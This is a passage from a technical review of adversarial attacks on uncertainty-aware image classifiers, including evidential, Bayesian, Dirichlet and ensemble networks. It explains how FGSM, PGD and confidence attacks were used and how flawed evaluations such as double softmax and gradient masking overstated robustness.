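Tests on noise cannot show what happens to labels, so the experiments that started from real images are more informative. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replace the softmax with a layer whose outputs cannot be negative and treat each output as an amount of evidence. If eₖ is the evidence for class k and K is the number of classes, then

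S = Σₖ (eₖ + 1), pₖ = (eₖ + 1)/S, u = K/S

Here pₖ is the average probability of class k, and u is the uncertainty. With ten digits and 40 units of evidence for "3", S is 50, the probability of "3" is 41/50 or 82%, and the uncertainty is 0.2. With no evidence, every digit has a probability of 10% and the uncertainty is 1.

The training loss combines the squared error of these probabilities with their variance. It also penalises evidence for wrong classes, so the evidence shrinks towards zero on inputs the network cannot classify. The penalty grows over the first ten passes through the training data, because applying it at full strength from the start could suppress the evidence for difficult images before the network has learned to classify them.

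Sensoy and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST and on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The networks correctly classified 99.3% of ordinary MNIST images and 83% of ordinary images from the five CIFAR-10 classes, close to the best of the compared methods. The researchers then attacked each network with FGSM, using the network's own weights, and plotted accuracy and entropy against perturbation size.

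Sensoy and colleagues describe their evidential method as more robust to attack, but on MNIST that description fits its uncertainty better than its accuracy. The dropout network was the most accurate under attack, though it was highly confident in its wrong answers. The evidential network made more errors but was very uncertain about them. On the five CIFAR classes, it was again more uncertain about its errors than the other networks, which remained overconfident.

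FGSM is a weak test of that uncertainty. In the example with 40 units of evidence, the usual loss is −ln 0.82, or 0.2. Removing the evidence for "3" would raise the loss to 2.3, and moving all 40 units to "8" would raise it to 3.9. Removal alone therefore achieves more than half of the possible increase, and it leaves the network with maximum uncertainty. If FGSM's single step only reduces the evidence for the correct class, the attack may look detected, even if a longer search could have built up evidence for a wrong class.

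A longer search can also stall, because the evidence layer outputs zero for any negative input and has zero gradient there. Once the evidence for all ten classes is zero, an attack on the network's output has no gradient to follow. A tester would need to keep the attack out of that region or base it on the values just before the evidence layer. Other groups later tested evidential networks with stronger attacks.

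Sensoy and colleagues left the deep ensemble out of the attack tests because its training had included adversarial examples. This kept the comparison fair among methods without such training, but the tests don't show how much better or worse an evidential network does than a method trained that way.

### Neurons with a limited range

Grezes built the fading response of radial basis functions into every neuron of a deep network. An ordinary neuron computes a weighted sum ℓ of its inputs and passes it through an activation function a. A finite Gaussian neuron multiplies the result by a factor g that shrinks with distance from a centre c:

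y = a(ℓ) · g, where g = exp(−‖x − c‖² / σ²)

σ sets the neuron's range. If the squared distance from the centre is 100, a range of 10 gives g = 0.37, while a range of 1 gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is practically zero. In later layers, each neuron also multiplies its output by the largest g in the previous layer. If the whole first layer outputs zero, so does the rest of the network, and the softmax gives all classes the same probability.

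An engineer can convert an existing network by copying its weights and choosing ranges large enough that its answers on the training data don't change. Retraining with a penalty on σ² then shrinks the ranges. Grezes compared an ordinary MNIST network with a converted copy, a copy retrained for one pass through the data, and a copy retrained for 100 passes with a far larger penalty. All four classified about 97% of test digits correctly.

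His rule counts only errors made with more than 50% confidence. By that rule, FGSM never succeeded against the network with the longest retraining. Against the other two Gaussian networks, FGSM worked about as well with small perturbations as it did against the ordinary network, but it stopped working once the perturbations exceeded a certain size.

A larger budget cannot make an attacker weaker, because it permits every change that a smaller one permits. FGSM succeeded less often at larger budgets because it always uses the full budget, so it overshot the errors and landed where the neurons are silent. An attacker could take the smaller step instead, so the converted network is at least as vulnerable at any larger budget as at the one where FGSM did most damage.

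The network with the longest retraining needs a different explanation, since even the smallest attack budget stopped it from predicting any class. Grezes plotted its output in a plane through one test digit, spanned by the direction of the attack and a random direction. The network predicted a class only at the original image. In that example, random changes also stopped it from predicting a class, so it was not detecting attacks in particular. A little noise from a scanner might have the same effect.

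Yet the same network made predictions all along the straight line between two real digits, an 8 and a 4. Its label can therefore change in some directions without any refusal. FGSM does not search for these directions, and it is unknown whether a small perturbation budget is enough to change the label along any of them.

The silent zones can also mask gradients. The gradient of a finite Gaussian neuron with respect to its input is

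∂y/∂xᵢ = g · [wᵢ · a′(ℓ) − 2(xᵢ − cᵢ) · a(ℓ) / σ²]

Every term contains g, so the gradient vanishes wherever the neuron is silent. FGSM computes its gradient at the original image, where the neurons are active, so it has a gradient to follow for its single step. In the network with the longest retraining, the neurons would probably already be silent at PGD's random starting point, and the network could appear perfectly robust because PGD never searched. Square Attack would have the same problem, because it compares outputs and the output there would be constant. Better tests would start PGD at the original image with very small steps, or make adversarial examples on the converted network and transfer them. Grezes left transfer and black-box attacks to future work.

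Grezes used stronger attacks on a second task, recognising 30 spoken words in one-second recordings. The ordinary network and its Gaussian versions all classified between 84% and 86% of test recordings correctly. PGD, with up to 50 steps, fooled the Gaussian networks as reliably as the ordinary one, so the Gaussian neurons' silence evidently did not stop the attack here. He concluded that a new kind of neuron will probably not be enough to protect networks.

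Every converted network resisted the Carlini-Wagner attack better than the ordinary network except the one retrained longest, which had made almost no confident predictions on white noise. The converted network without retraining behaved just like the ordinary network on white noise, yet it resisted the attack better. In this one experiment, low confidence on noise was a poor predictor of resistance.

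### Kernel density networks and forests

Dey and colleagues apply a similar idea after training. Their kernel repair, described earlier, gives each region containing training data a Gaussian function and classifies an input by the nearest one. They call the repaired ReLU networks kernel density networks. The method also works on decision forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, because a forest divides its input space into regions too.

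The repair finds the nearest region using a distance based on the structure of the trained model. For a forest, the distance between two inputs is the share of trees in which they end at different leaves. For a network, it is the share of paths from the first layer to the last along which the two inputs activate different units. The repair mainly affects unfamiliar inputs. The table shows results for image classifiers before and after the repair.

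| Training data | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence on errors | Out-of-distribution error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.1% → 97.5% | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.76 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.01 (house numbers) |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.7% → 85.5% | 0.10 → 0.02 | 0.46 → 0.41 | 0.20 → 0.12 (house numbers) |
| SVHN | 93.5% → 92.8% | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.82 → 0.63 | 0.40 → 0.14 (CIFAR-10) |

On 45 tabular datasets, the repair also brought confidence on inputs far from the training data much closer to the base rates, while standard calibration methods did not. Dey and colleagues then trained a network to distinguish circles from rectangles and showed it blends of the two. Only the repaired version of the network lost confidence on the blends.

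None of their main experiments includes a label attack. Confidence on ordinary errors only hints at what such an attack would show. On CIFAR-10 it fell by 0.11 to 0.65, which is still fairly high for errors that no attack had caused.

A standard gradient attack would be a poor test of this method. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and a region contains nine training images of cats and one of a dog. If G is the value of the region's Gaussian at the input and c is the small constant added to every class, the probability of "cat" is

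(9G + c) / (10G + 2c)

The confidence is about 90% near the centre of the region and falls towards, but never below, 50% as G shrinks. The label can change only if another region becomes the nearest. Which region is nearest depends on which units are on or off, so it changes in jumps, and the gradient contains no information about it. FGSM would mostly push the image away from the centre and lower the confidence, and a tester might conclude that the labels were robust.

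An attacker could avoid the problem by making adversarial examples on the original network. For the image classifiers, Dey and colleagues fit the Gaussians to the output of an encoder, a large network that turns each photograph into a list of numbers. If a small change to a cat photograph gives it nearly the same encoding as a dog photograph from the training set, the repaired classifier will treat it as a familiar kind of dog photograph. The repair doesn't alter the encoder in a way that would make such changes harder to find.

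### Recurring design faults

The table sets out the design of the tests.

| Test | Starting point | Attack | What the attack raises | What the researchers report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues | Digits | FGSM | Loss on the correct class | Errors and confidence |
| Hein and colleagues, first test | Noise | PGD, 200 steps | Confidence in any class | Confidence |
| Hein and colleagues, second test | Test images | PGD, 80 steps | Loss on the correct class | Confidence |
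| Kristiadi and colleagues | Noise | PGD, 40 steps | Confidence of the unrepaired network | Confidence |
| Sensoy and colleagues | Test images | FGSM | Loss on the correct class | Accuracy and entropy |
| Grezes, digits | Test images | FGSM | Loss on the correct class | Confident errors |
| Grezes, speech | Test recordings | PGD, Carlini-Wagner | Loss, or the lead of a wrong class | Confident errors |

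The most obvious fault in these tests is that the attacks are weak. Goodfellow, Sensoy, Grezes and their colleagues used only a single FGSM step in their tests on digits. That is understandable for Goodfellow's 2014 test, but the others could have used PGD. When Grezes and colleagues did use PGD, the protection disappeared, but they had also changed the task and the type of network, so the attack may not be the only reason.

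Attacks that start from noise test a different threat. An attacker who can submit any image, for instance to unlock a phone with face recognition, may need only a meaningless pattern that the classifier accepts. Low confidence on noise protects against this, but it is not direct evidence of whether the classifier resists an attacker who has to keep a stop sign looking like a stop sign.

The remaining fault is that the attacks were not adapted to the repair. A system that refuses uncertain inputs fails when a wrong class receives high confidence on a slightly altered real image. The matching attack would therefore solve

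maximise pₖ(x′) over all classes k ≠ y, subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

with pₖ taken from the repaired classifier and x a real image of class y. None of these researchers describes such an attack. Maximising the ordinary loss is not the same when there are more than two classes, since the loss also rises when the correct class loses probability to all the others at once. With the objective above, a silent network or one without evidence scores only 10% on ten classes. An attacker who keeps the best point found so far would therefore treat such a region as a failure, and go back to search elsewhere.

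## Independent attacks on Bayesian and Dirichlet classifiers

Other researchers ran the adaptive attacks that most researchers who proposed repairs had not tried. They mainly attacked Bayesian networks, because several studies had claimed that these networks resist or at least detect adversarial examples.

### Breaking dropout uncertainty

Feinman and colleagues had proposed to detect attacks with dropout. Their detector runs a network many times with different units switched off and refuses any input on which the predictions vary too much. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested it along with nine other detectors. The uncertainty score is

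U(x) = (1/L) Σᵣ ‖Fᵣ(x)‖² − ‖(1/L) Σᵣ Fᵣ(x)‖²

Fᵣ(x) is the list of class probabilities in run r, and L is the number of runs. If all runs agree, U is zero. With two classes, U is 0.02 if half the runs give "cat" 95% and the other half give it 75%. Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs and a threshold of 0.02. On MNIST, the detector flagged 96% of the adversarial examples made with FGSM or with JSMA, an attack that changes few pixels, and fewer than 1% of ordinary digits.

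When the attacker ignored the detector, it also caught 75% of adversarial examples from the much stronger Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner then attacked the network and the detector together. They first treated "adversarial" as an eleventh class and looked for images that the combined system would assign to a wrong ordinary class. The detector still caught 60% of the resulting images, which they traced to their loss function. U depends on probabilities that can vary by several orders of magnitude, so no single constant could balance the size of the change to the image against the success of the attack.

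Their second attempt left U out of the loss. They drew K fixed networks, each with different units switched off, and added up the Carlini-Wagner losses of all of them:

ℓ′(x′) = Σⱼ ℓⱼ(x′), for j from 1 to K

If all of these networks predict the target class, further random runs will probably predict it too, and U will be small. Summing the Carlini-Wagner loss over them wastes less effort on networks that the attack has already fooled than summing the usual loss would, because the Carlini-Wagner loss stops falling once the target class leads by a set margin.

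This attack succeeded 98% of the time, but dropout forced it to make larger changes. The average ℓ2 change on MNIST rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which a person may begin to notice. On CIFAR-10's colour photographs it rose about fivefold to 1.1, which is still invisible. Carlini and Wagner explain that fooling a randomised network is about as hard as fooling a separately trained one. They called dropout the only one of the ten defences that they had not completely broken.

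A second detector by Feinman and colleagues resembles the distance-based repairs. It uses a kernel fitted to the network's encodings in the last hidden layer to measure how close an image lies to training images of the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial examples scored as more typical than the original images, even though the attack was not designed to evade the detector.

### Low uncertainty as a condition of the attack

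Carlini and Wagner lowered the uncertainty indirectly, by making the random networks agree. Grosse, Smith and colleagues made low uncertainty an explicit condition in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*. They looked for the smallest change δ to an input x that satisfies two constraints:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to confidence(x + δ) > 0.95 and uncertainty(x + δ) ≤ uncertainty(x)

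The attack searches for an input that makes the classifier confident in the wrong class and no more uncertain than it was about the original. A Bayesian network's uncertainty changes too abruptly for this search, so the adversarial inputs were created on a Gaussian process classifier, whose output is smoother, and then transferred to Bayesian networks.

The attack succeeded on every input to the Gaussian process, although the confidence often ended just short of the goal, at about 94.8%. Adding the uncertainty constraint raised the average change per feature only from 0.029 to 0.030 for telling 3s from 8s, and left it at 0.053 for telling 1s from 9s.

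On ordinary images and on examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack, the Bayesian network was more uncertain when it was wrong. The transferred examples also reversed this pattern, making the network confident in many of its errors and unsure about some images that it classified correctly.

The tasks were small, with two classes each and only 750 training examples for the Gaussian process. Some changes were large, averaging 0.194 per feature for trousers and ankle boots. The experiment shows that confident errors with low uncertainty exist and can transfer, but it does not give a success rate at a standard perturbation budget.

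### A Bayesian network trained on attacks

Liu and colleagues combined Bayesian weights with adversarial training in a method called Adv-BNN, and reported that it was more robust than adversarial training alone. They tested it with a PGD attack that drew one new set of weights at each step. Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, objected that the gradient from a single draw can point in an unrepresentative direction, and averaged the gradients over several draws. The table shows accuracy on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes.

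| Network | No attack | Budget 0.035: one draw | Budget 0.035: averaged | Budget 0.07: one draw | Budget 0.07: averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, ordinary | 53.9% | 30.6% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN trained on the averaged attack | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

At the larger budget, averaging gradients over Adv-BNN's random weights raised the attack's success rate from 65% to 86%. The rate against the ordinary network, which has no random weights to average over, was 80%. Training Adv-BNN on the averaged attack lowered the success rate against it to 75%, but Zimmermann thinks this small advantage over the ordinary network may be a result of tuning. Even his attack may be too weak, because averaging gradients is generally less effective than following the gradient of the loss of the average prediction.

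### Errors in published tests

Feng and colleagues checked the code of four studies that had reported robust Bayesian networks and found errors in all four. These were the only studies that they knew of that made such a claim, had public code and had not yet been refuted.

All the studies applied the softmax function twice. Standard attack software is written for networks that output logits, and it applies the softmax itself. A Bayesian network averages the probabilities from many draws, so its output has already been through a softmax. The second softmax makes the probabilities much more even. With ten classes, a probability of 1 becomes 0.23 and a probability of 0 becomes 0.085. The loss then stays between 1.46 and 2.46 however badly the network errs, so the attack gets little information about its progress.

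Carbone et al. and Bortolussi et al. averaged gradients and also trained networks with logits so large that the calculation overflowed, which made the gradient exactly zero for a large share of the images. This is a case of gradient masking. Feng et al. divided the logits by 100 during the attack and then tested the resulting images on the unmodified networks.

Zhang and colleagues, who had attacked a single random draw, also used a PGD step size of at least 10,000 on pixel values between 0 and 1. Each step therefore moved nearly every pixel to the edge of its permitted range, so the attack jumped between extreme points instead of gradually approaching an error. Feng and colleagues reduced the step size to a tenth of the perturbation budget.

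The table shows robust accuracy on MNIST before and after the corrections. For Zhang and colleagues' method, the "before" figures come from a rerun with the original settings.

| Network and budget | FGSM before | FGSM after | PGD before | PGD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbone, Bortolussi: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 0.3 | 96.0% | 11.6% | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Carbone, Bortolussi: variational inference, 0.3 | 93.6% | 51.5% | 93.8% | 0.07% |
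| Zhang: variational with a training penalty, 0.16 | 44.2% | 24.0% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| Zhang: variational with a training penalty, 0.3 | 25.3% | 8.6% | 3.6% | 0.04% |

The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) network classified 95.9% of unattacked digits correctly in the retest, so the corrected PGD attack succeeded on 98% of those digits. In the original figures, PGD appeared to do less damage than the weaker FGSM, which was a warning sign. Feng and colleagues corrected several errors at once, so the table does not show how much each one contributed.

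Smith and Gal had claimed that epistemic uncertainty helps to detect attacks on photographs of cats and dogs. Their code contained two further errors:

- **Leaked batch statistics.** Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network by their mean and spread. In training, these statistics come from the current batch of images, but in testing they should be fixed. The code left the layers in training mode and processed ordinary, attacked and noisy images in separate batches, so the statistics could reveal which kind of image the batch contained.
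- **Damaged comparison images.** The code clipped the noisy images to values between 0 and 1, although their scale was 0 to 255. Almost every pixel became 0 or 1, and the images came out very similar to each other. The network was therefore very sure about the noisy images and accepted them, while it refused ordinary and attacked ones. This made the detection curves look too good.

After the corrections, the detector did no better than random refusal, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty. Feng and colleagues then noticed that gradients shrank during a longer PGD attack, another sign of masking. They first attacked the network with dropout switched off, then used 40 more steps to lower the full network's uncertainty. With a budget of 10/255, this attack reduced the network's accuracy to 2% and evaded the detector.

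Feng and colleagues found the same mistakes, the double softmax and the averaged gradients, in code by Wicker and colleagues (2021). With these mistakes, HMC had a robust accuracy of 40% on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The corrected figure would be about 6%. Two other studies, by Uchendu and colleagues and by Pang and colleagues, also reported robust Bayesian networks, but neither had released code to check.

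### Four Bayesian methods under the same attack

Correcting the old experiments didn't show whether better Bayesian methods would resist attacks better, so Feng and colleagues trained new networks with four Bayesian methods. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the most exact of the four, but they could run it only on a network with about 100,000 weights. Dropout needs the least computation. Parameter-space variational inference (PSVI) gives each weight its own Gaussian distribution. Function-space variational inference (FSVI) instead fits a distribution over the functions the network can compute, and was among the best methods for estimating uncertainty at the time.

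On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the results were as follows.

| Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD | FGSM success rate | PGD success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 94.1% | 26.5% | 4.2% | 72% | 96% |
| PSVI | 94.8% | 37.2% | 5.3% | 61% | 94% |
| FSVI | 93.5% | 43.9% | 5.2% | 53% | 94% |
| Ordinary | 93.5% | 24.0% | 4.7% | 74% | 95% |

FSVI's large robustness advantage under FGSM disappears under PGD, so testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness. The remaining differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs of PSVI, which was about 2.3 percentage points.

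The more exact method did no better on the smaller datasets. On MNIST, PGD succeeded on 99.4% of the digits that the HMC network had classified correctly, compared with 98.9% for an ordinary network of the same design. On FashionMNIST, the rates were 93% and 91%. Since these attacks already broke every network, Feng and colleagues did not tune them further, but they expect tuning would bring robust accuracy close to zero.

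The standard budgets might be too large to reveal a modest benefit, so the researchers also tried smaller ones. They found no clear advantage for Bayesian networks at these budgets, and robust accuracy depended heavily on the random seed and training settings. A single comparison at a small budget could therefore favour either kind of network by chance.

### Detecting the attacks

A Bayesian network that mislabels attacked images could still be useful if it rejected them as too uncertain. To test this, Feng and colleagues designed a two-stage attack, PGD+. The first 40 steps change the predicted label, as in ordinary PGD. The next 40 start from the resulting image and lower the network's uncertainty, while staying within the allowed distance of the original. Because this stage starts from a wrong label, the easiest way to lower uncertainty is usually to give the wrong class more probability.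 PGD+ worked better than 80 steps of ordinary PGD and better than optimizing a weighted sum of both goals. It also does not need to know the true class.

The measure is average selective accuracy, described earlier, on equal numbers of ordinary and attacked images. If every attack succeeds, refusing images at random scores 50%, and Feng and colleagues give scores of 87.5% for a perfect detector and 12.5% for the worst possible one.

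Those two limits are calculated as if accuracy changed linearly with the number of images refused, which is only approximately right. Suppose a system classifies 50 ordinary images correctly and 50 attacked images incorrectly, and a perfect detector refuses 25 of the attacked ones. The system is then right on 50 of the remaining 75 images, or 67%, while the linear calculation gives 75%. The exact limits are about 85% and 15%.

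| Data | Method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| MNIST | Dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| MNIST | PSVI | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| MNIST | FSVI | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| FashionMNIST | Dropout | 75.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| FashionMNIST | PSVI | 62.0% | 30.7% | 24.9% |
| FashionMNIST | FSVI | 69.6% | 30.9% | 24.2% |
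| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | PSVI | 82.4% | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | FSVI | 85.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

FGSM scores are high partly because the attack leaves many predicted labels correct. When the researchers replaced it with random noise of the same size, every method scored above 97%, so the networks handled unoptimised changes well.

Under PGD, most scores are far below 50%, which means that the systems refused ordinary images before attacked ones. PGD does not target uncertainty, but raising the loss can have this effect. With two classes, for example, the loss is 0.7 when the network gives each class 50%, the point of greatest uncertainty. To raise the loss further, an attack must make the network more certain of the wrong class, and at a loss of 4.6 the network is 99% certain of it. A single FGSM step may leave an image near the 50% point, where an uncertainty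 threshold catches it, while PGD continues past that point towards confidence in the wrong class.

For FSVI on CIFAR-10, the average loss on accepted images, again averaged over refusal rates, was 1.1 under FGSM and 10.2 under PGD. A loss of 10.2 corresponds to a probability of about 0.004% for the correct class. Because the uncertainty was also low, this suggests that under PGD the network typically gave nearly all its probability to one wrong class instead of spreading it over all nine.

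HMC on MNIST is the exception. Its score stayed near 60%, so its uncertainty still separated attacked from ordinary digits better than chance. Its average loss under PGD was 4.1, compared with 7.5 to 10.4 for the other methods, so its errors were less confident. The gain may come from a better approximation to the exact Bayesian weights, but the attack may also have been too weak. PGD+ used only ten draws of the weights per step, which may give an unreliable gradient if the draws differ greatly. HMC lost its advantage on FashionMNIST, where it scored 41%, below random refusal. HMC takes too much computation to train larger networks, so it is unknown whether the advantage would hold for them.

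### Disguising unfamiliar inputs

Bayesian networks are often used to recognise out-of-distribution inputs, such as house numbers given to a network trained on CIFAR-10. Feng and colleagues mixed ordinary and unfamiliar images in equal numbers and attacked only the unfamiliar ones. None of the network's labels can be correct for these images, so the attack lowered the network's uncertainty. The table gives the average selective accuracy, with a range where it combines several methods.

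| Ordinary images | Unfamiliar images | Method | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | HMC | 83.9% | 61.0% | 47.2% |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | Other three | 83.9–84.1% | 48.2–60.0% | 15.5–20.0% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | HMC | 77.6% | 61.9% | 45.1% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | Other three | 75.3–77.1% | 28.9–46.5% | 15.2–21.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Dropout, PSVI, FSVI | 77.5–80.5% | 73.0–78.2% | 15.2–15.3% |

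Without an attack, the MNIST networks were almost perfect detectors, scoring close to the maximum possible of about 85%. Under PGD, the CIFAR-10 networks scored the minimum possible, about 15%. If one of these networks refused half of its inputs, it would refuse nearly all the ordinary photographs and classify the perturbed images of house numbers. HMC again did better than the other methods, but slightly worse than refusing inputs at random.

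For an uncertainty repair, this failure matters more than the failure of the labels, because the repair is supposed to improve the recognition of unfamiliar inputs. The attack is also easier than a label attack, since it succeeds if the classifier gives any answer confidently.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, confirmed the weakness with a different attack. They trained a small Bayesian network on MNIST digits, then attacked images of both digits and unfamiliar letters. The attack tries to bring the average prediction close to a chosen target, such as equal probabilities for all ten digits. Its gradient is a product of two averages over the random weights. They estimated each average from separate draws because reusing the same draws would bias the gradient estimate.

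With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the attack nearly eliminated the difference between the network's uncertainty on digits and on letters. Spread evenly over all 784 pixels, a change of that size would move each by 0.018. Making the network unsure about digits was easier than making it sure about letters, so an attacker who only wants to overload a system's human reviewers has the easier task. The network had just two hidden layers of ten neurons, so the result is weak evidence about larger networks.

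### Four Dirichlet classifiers

Dirichlet classifiers are more uncertain when they output less evidence. As with the evidential network described earlier, a single FGSM step may mainly remove evidence for the correct class, which raises the uncertainty and exposes the attack. PGD takes more steps, so it has more opportunity to shift the evidence to a wrong class, which would keep the uncertainty low.

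Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, attacked four kinds of Dirichlet classifier. The first was the evidential network. The second, the Prior Network, learns to output little evidence on out-of-distribution examples supplied during training. The third, the Posterior Network, bases the evidence on how densely the training data cover the area around an input's encoding. The fourth learns to imitate the spread of an ensemble's predictions.

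Besides label attacks, the researchers used uncertainty attacks, which change how certain the classifier appears. The uncertainty estimates were not robust when used to tell correct predictions from wrong ones, detect adversarial examples, or separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

Kopetzki and colleagues also tried to make the uncertainty estimates more robust. Adversarial training had only a minor effect, but median smoothing helped significantly. This method adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, computes the uncertainty of each copy, and reports the median.

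The median comes with a guarantee. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let qₚ(x) be the value below which a share p of the noisy copies' uncertainties fall. For every altered input x′ within an ℓ2 distance ε of x,

q_a(x) ≤ median uncertainty at x′ ≤ q_b(x), with a = Φ(−ε/σ) and b = Φ(ε/σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The guarantee holds because shifting the centre of Gaussian noise by ε can change the probability of any outcome by only a limited amount. With σ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, a is 31% and b is 69%. Suppose 31% of an image's noisy copies have an uncertainty below 0.1 and 69% have one below 0.3. Any attack within the budget then leaves the median uncertainty between 0.1 and 0.3, so a system that refuses inputs with a median above 0.4 will not refuse this image.

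The protection weakens quickly as the attack budget grows. At ε = 3σ, the limits on the median are the 0.1% and 99.9% points, so it could take almost any value. More noise would restore the guarantee but make the images harder to classify. The certificate also covers only the uncertainty score, not the label. It doesn't show that the score is useful either, since a classifier that gave every input the same uncertainty would have a perfect certificate.

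### Deep ensembles and recent tests

Goodfellow and colleagues' ensemble of twelve MNIST networks misclassified 91% of digits after a single FGSM step, even though ensembles of separately trained networks often estimate uncertainty well and force an attacker to fool several networks at once. Later tests mostly found small gains in robustness or allowed only small perturbations.

*Diversity-Aware Agnostic Ensemble of Sharpness Minimizers* (2024) tested ensembles of three networks against PGD attacks on CIFAR-10. An ensemble trained by sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights that can change slightly without raising the loss, was 61.3% accurate at a budget of 1/255 and 27.6% at 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget. The study's own method, which also encourages the members to differ, reached 65.5% and 42.2%. The researchers deliberately chose a weak attack because none of the methods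 was designed for robustness and all might fail under a stronger one.

In *Bayesian Low-Rank LeArning (Bella)* (2024), full ensembles resisted FGSM on CIFAR-10 only slightly better than a Bayesian method that stores only small adjustments to one shared network. The researchers attribute the difference to the greater variety of weights in a full ensemble. In *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles* (2021), ensembles that estimated depth and the direction of surfaces in photographs did nearly as badly as a single network against a repeated-step version of FGSM. These tasks have no class labels, so the result applies only indirectly to classifiers.

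An attack can distort an ensemble's confidence without changing any of its predicted classes. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) did this to ensembles of ImageNet classifiers with a perturbation budget of 0.005. The error rate among accepted answers, averaged over refusal thresholds, rose about eightfold.

Some recent tests use the stronger attacks. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) evaluates variational Bayesian networks with 50-step PGD and PGD+, and measures the quality of the probabilities as well as accuracy. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), by contrast, relies partly on FGSM to compare ordinary, Bayesian and ensemble networks with a random-set network, which assigns probabilities to sets of classes. On MNIST it used budgets up to 0.05, a sixth of the usual 0.3. The Bayesian network was the most accurate at the smallest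 budgets but dropped sharply at larger ones, while the random-set network's accuracy stayed about the same. Accuracy that does not fall as the budget grows can be a sign of masked gradients, so the random-set network would need to be tested with an attack that does not depend on its gradients before the result could count as evidence of robustness.

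## Attacks on the confidence itself, and guarantees against them

Repairing a classifier's overconfidence should produce confidence scores that people can act on, for example by accepting the most confident predictions and checking the rest. An attacker can therefore do damage by altering these scores without changing any predicted label. Kopetzki and colleagues exploited this with uncertainty attacks on Dirichlet classifiers, and other researchers have attacked the confidence of ordinary networks, ensembles and language models.

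### Confident errors with unchanged labels

In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv describe an attack that makes a network surer of its errors than of its correct answers. It treats each image as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the confidence in the predicted class.
2. If the prediction is correct, move every colour value by ε in the direction that lowers the confidence. If it is wrong, move the values in the opposite direction.
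3. If this changes the predicted class, halve ε and try again, up to 15 times. If the class still changes, leave the image as it was.

The attack discards any change that alters a predicted label, so accuracy stays the same and a company that monitors only accuracy would not notice the attack. But the attacker needs to know which predictions are correct, and might learn this from another accurate model.

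An attacker can reorder predictions by confidence with smaller changes in confidence than flipping labels requires. If a two-class classifier has 76% confidence in a correct prediction and 70% in a wrong one, the attacker can reverse their order by lowering the first and raising the second by just over 3 points each. Flipping the correct label would take a drop of 26 points.

Galil and El-Yaniv attacked ImageNet classifiers and measured the error rate among the most confident predictions, averaged over every share of predictions a user might accept. In the tests below, they took gradients from separately trained ResNet50 networks and queried the target only for its labels. Perturbation budgets are in the ℓ∞ norm.

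| Classifier | Errors on all images | Average error among accepted: no attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 24.0% | 7.0% | 14.2% | 43.7% | 45.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 22.3% | 6.9% | 7.9% | 18.5% | 30.1% |
| Ensemble of five ResNet50s | 22.4% | 6.4% | 8.3% | 27.9% | 38.1% |
| MobileNetV2 with dropout | 28.2% | 9.5% | 10.4% | 21.3% | 27.5% |

Accepting predictions at random would give the error rate in the second column, so at ε = 0.005 a user of the ResNet50 would have done better to ignore its confidence. The worst possible ranking, with every error ahead of every correct answer, would score 58%. The ResNet50 was probably affected most because the attacker's networks shared its design. When the attacker used other designs against the ensemble, the ensemble's figure at ε = 0.005 was 18.2% instead of 27.9%.

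When an attacker had full access to EfficientNet and the same budget, almost all of the most confident fifth of the model's predictions were wrong. A change of 0.005 is little more than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The smallest budget in the table is an eighth of a step, so saving the image in such a file would erase the attack.

SelectiveNet, a network trained to refuse some inputs, was vulnerable too. It uses a separate output to decide whether to accept each prediction. On CIFAR-10, one version had an error rate of 0.67% on the images it accepted. A white-box attack on the separate output, with a budget of 0.005, raised the error rate to 7.7%. An attack on the ordinary softmax confidence raised it to 8.3%, even though the network did not use that confidence to decide which images to accept.

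### Making every input look certain

An attacker who doesn't know the true labels can still manipulate the uncertainty of every input. The attacker can lower it to get errors and unfamiliar inputs past a threshold, or raise it to overload the human reviewers. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) defines both attacks and tests the first on CIFAR-10.

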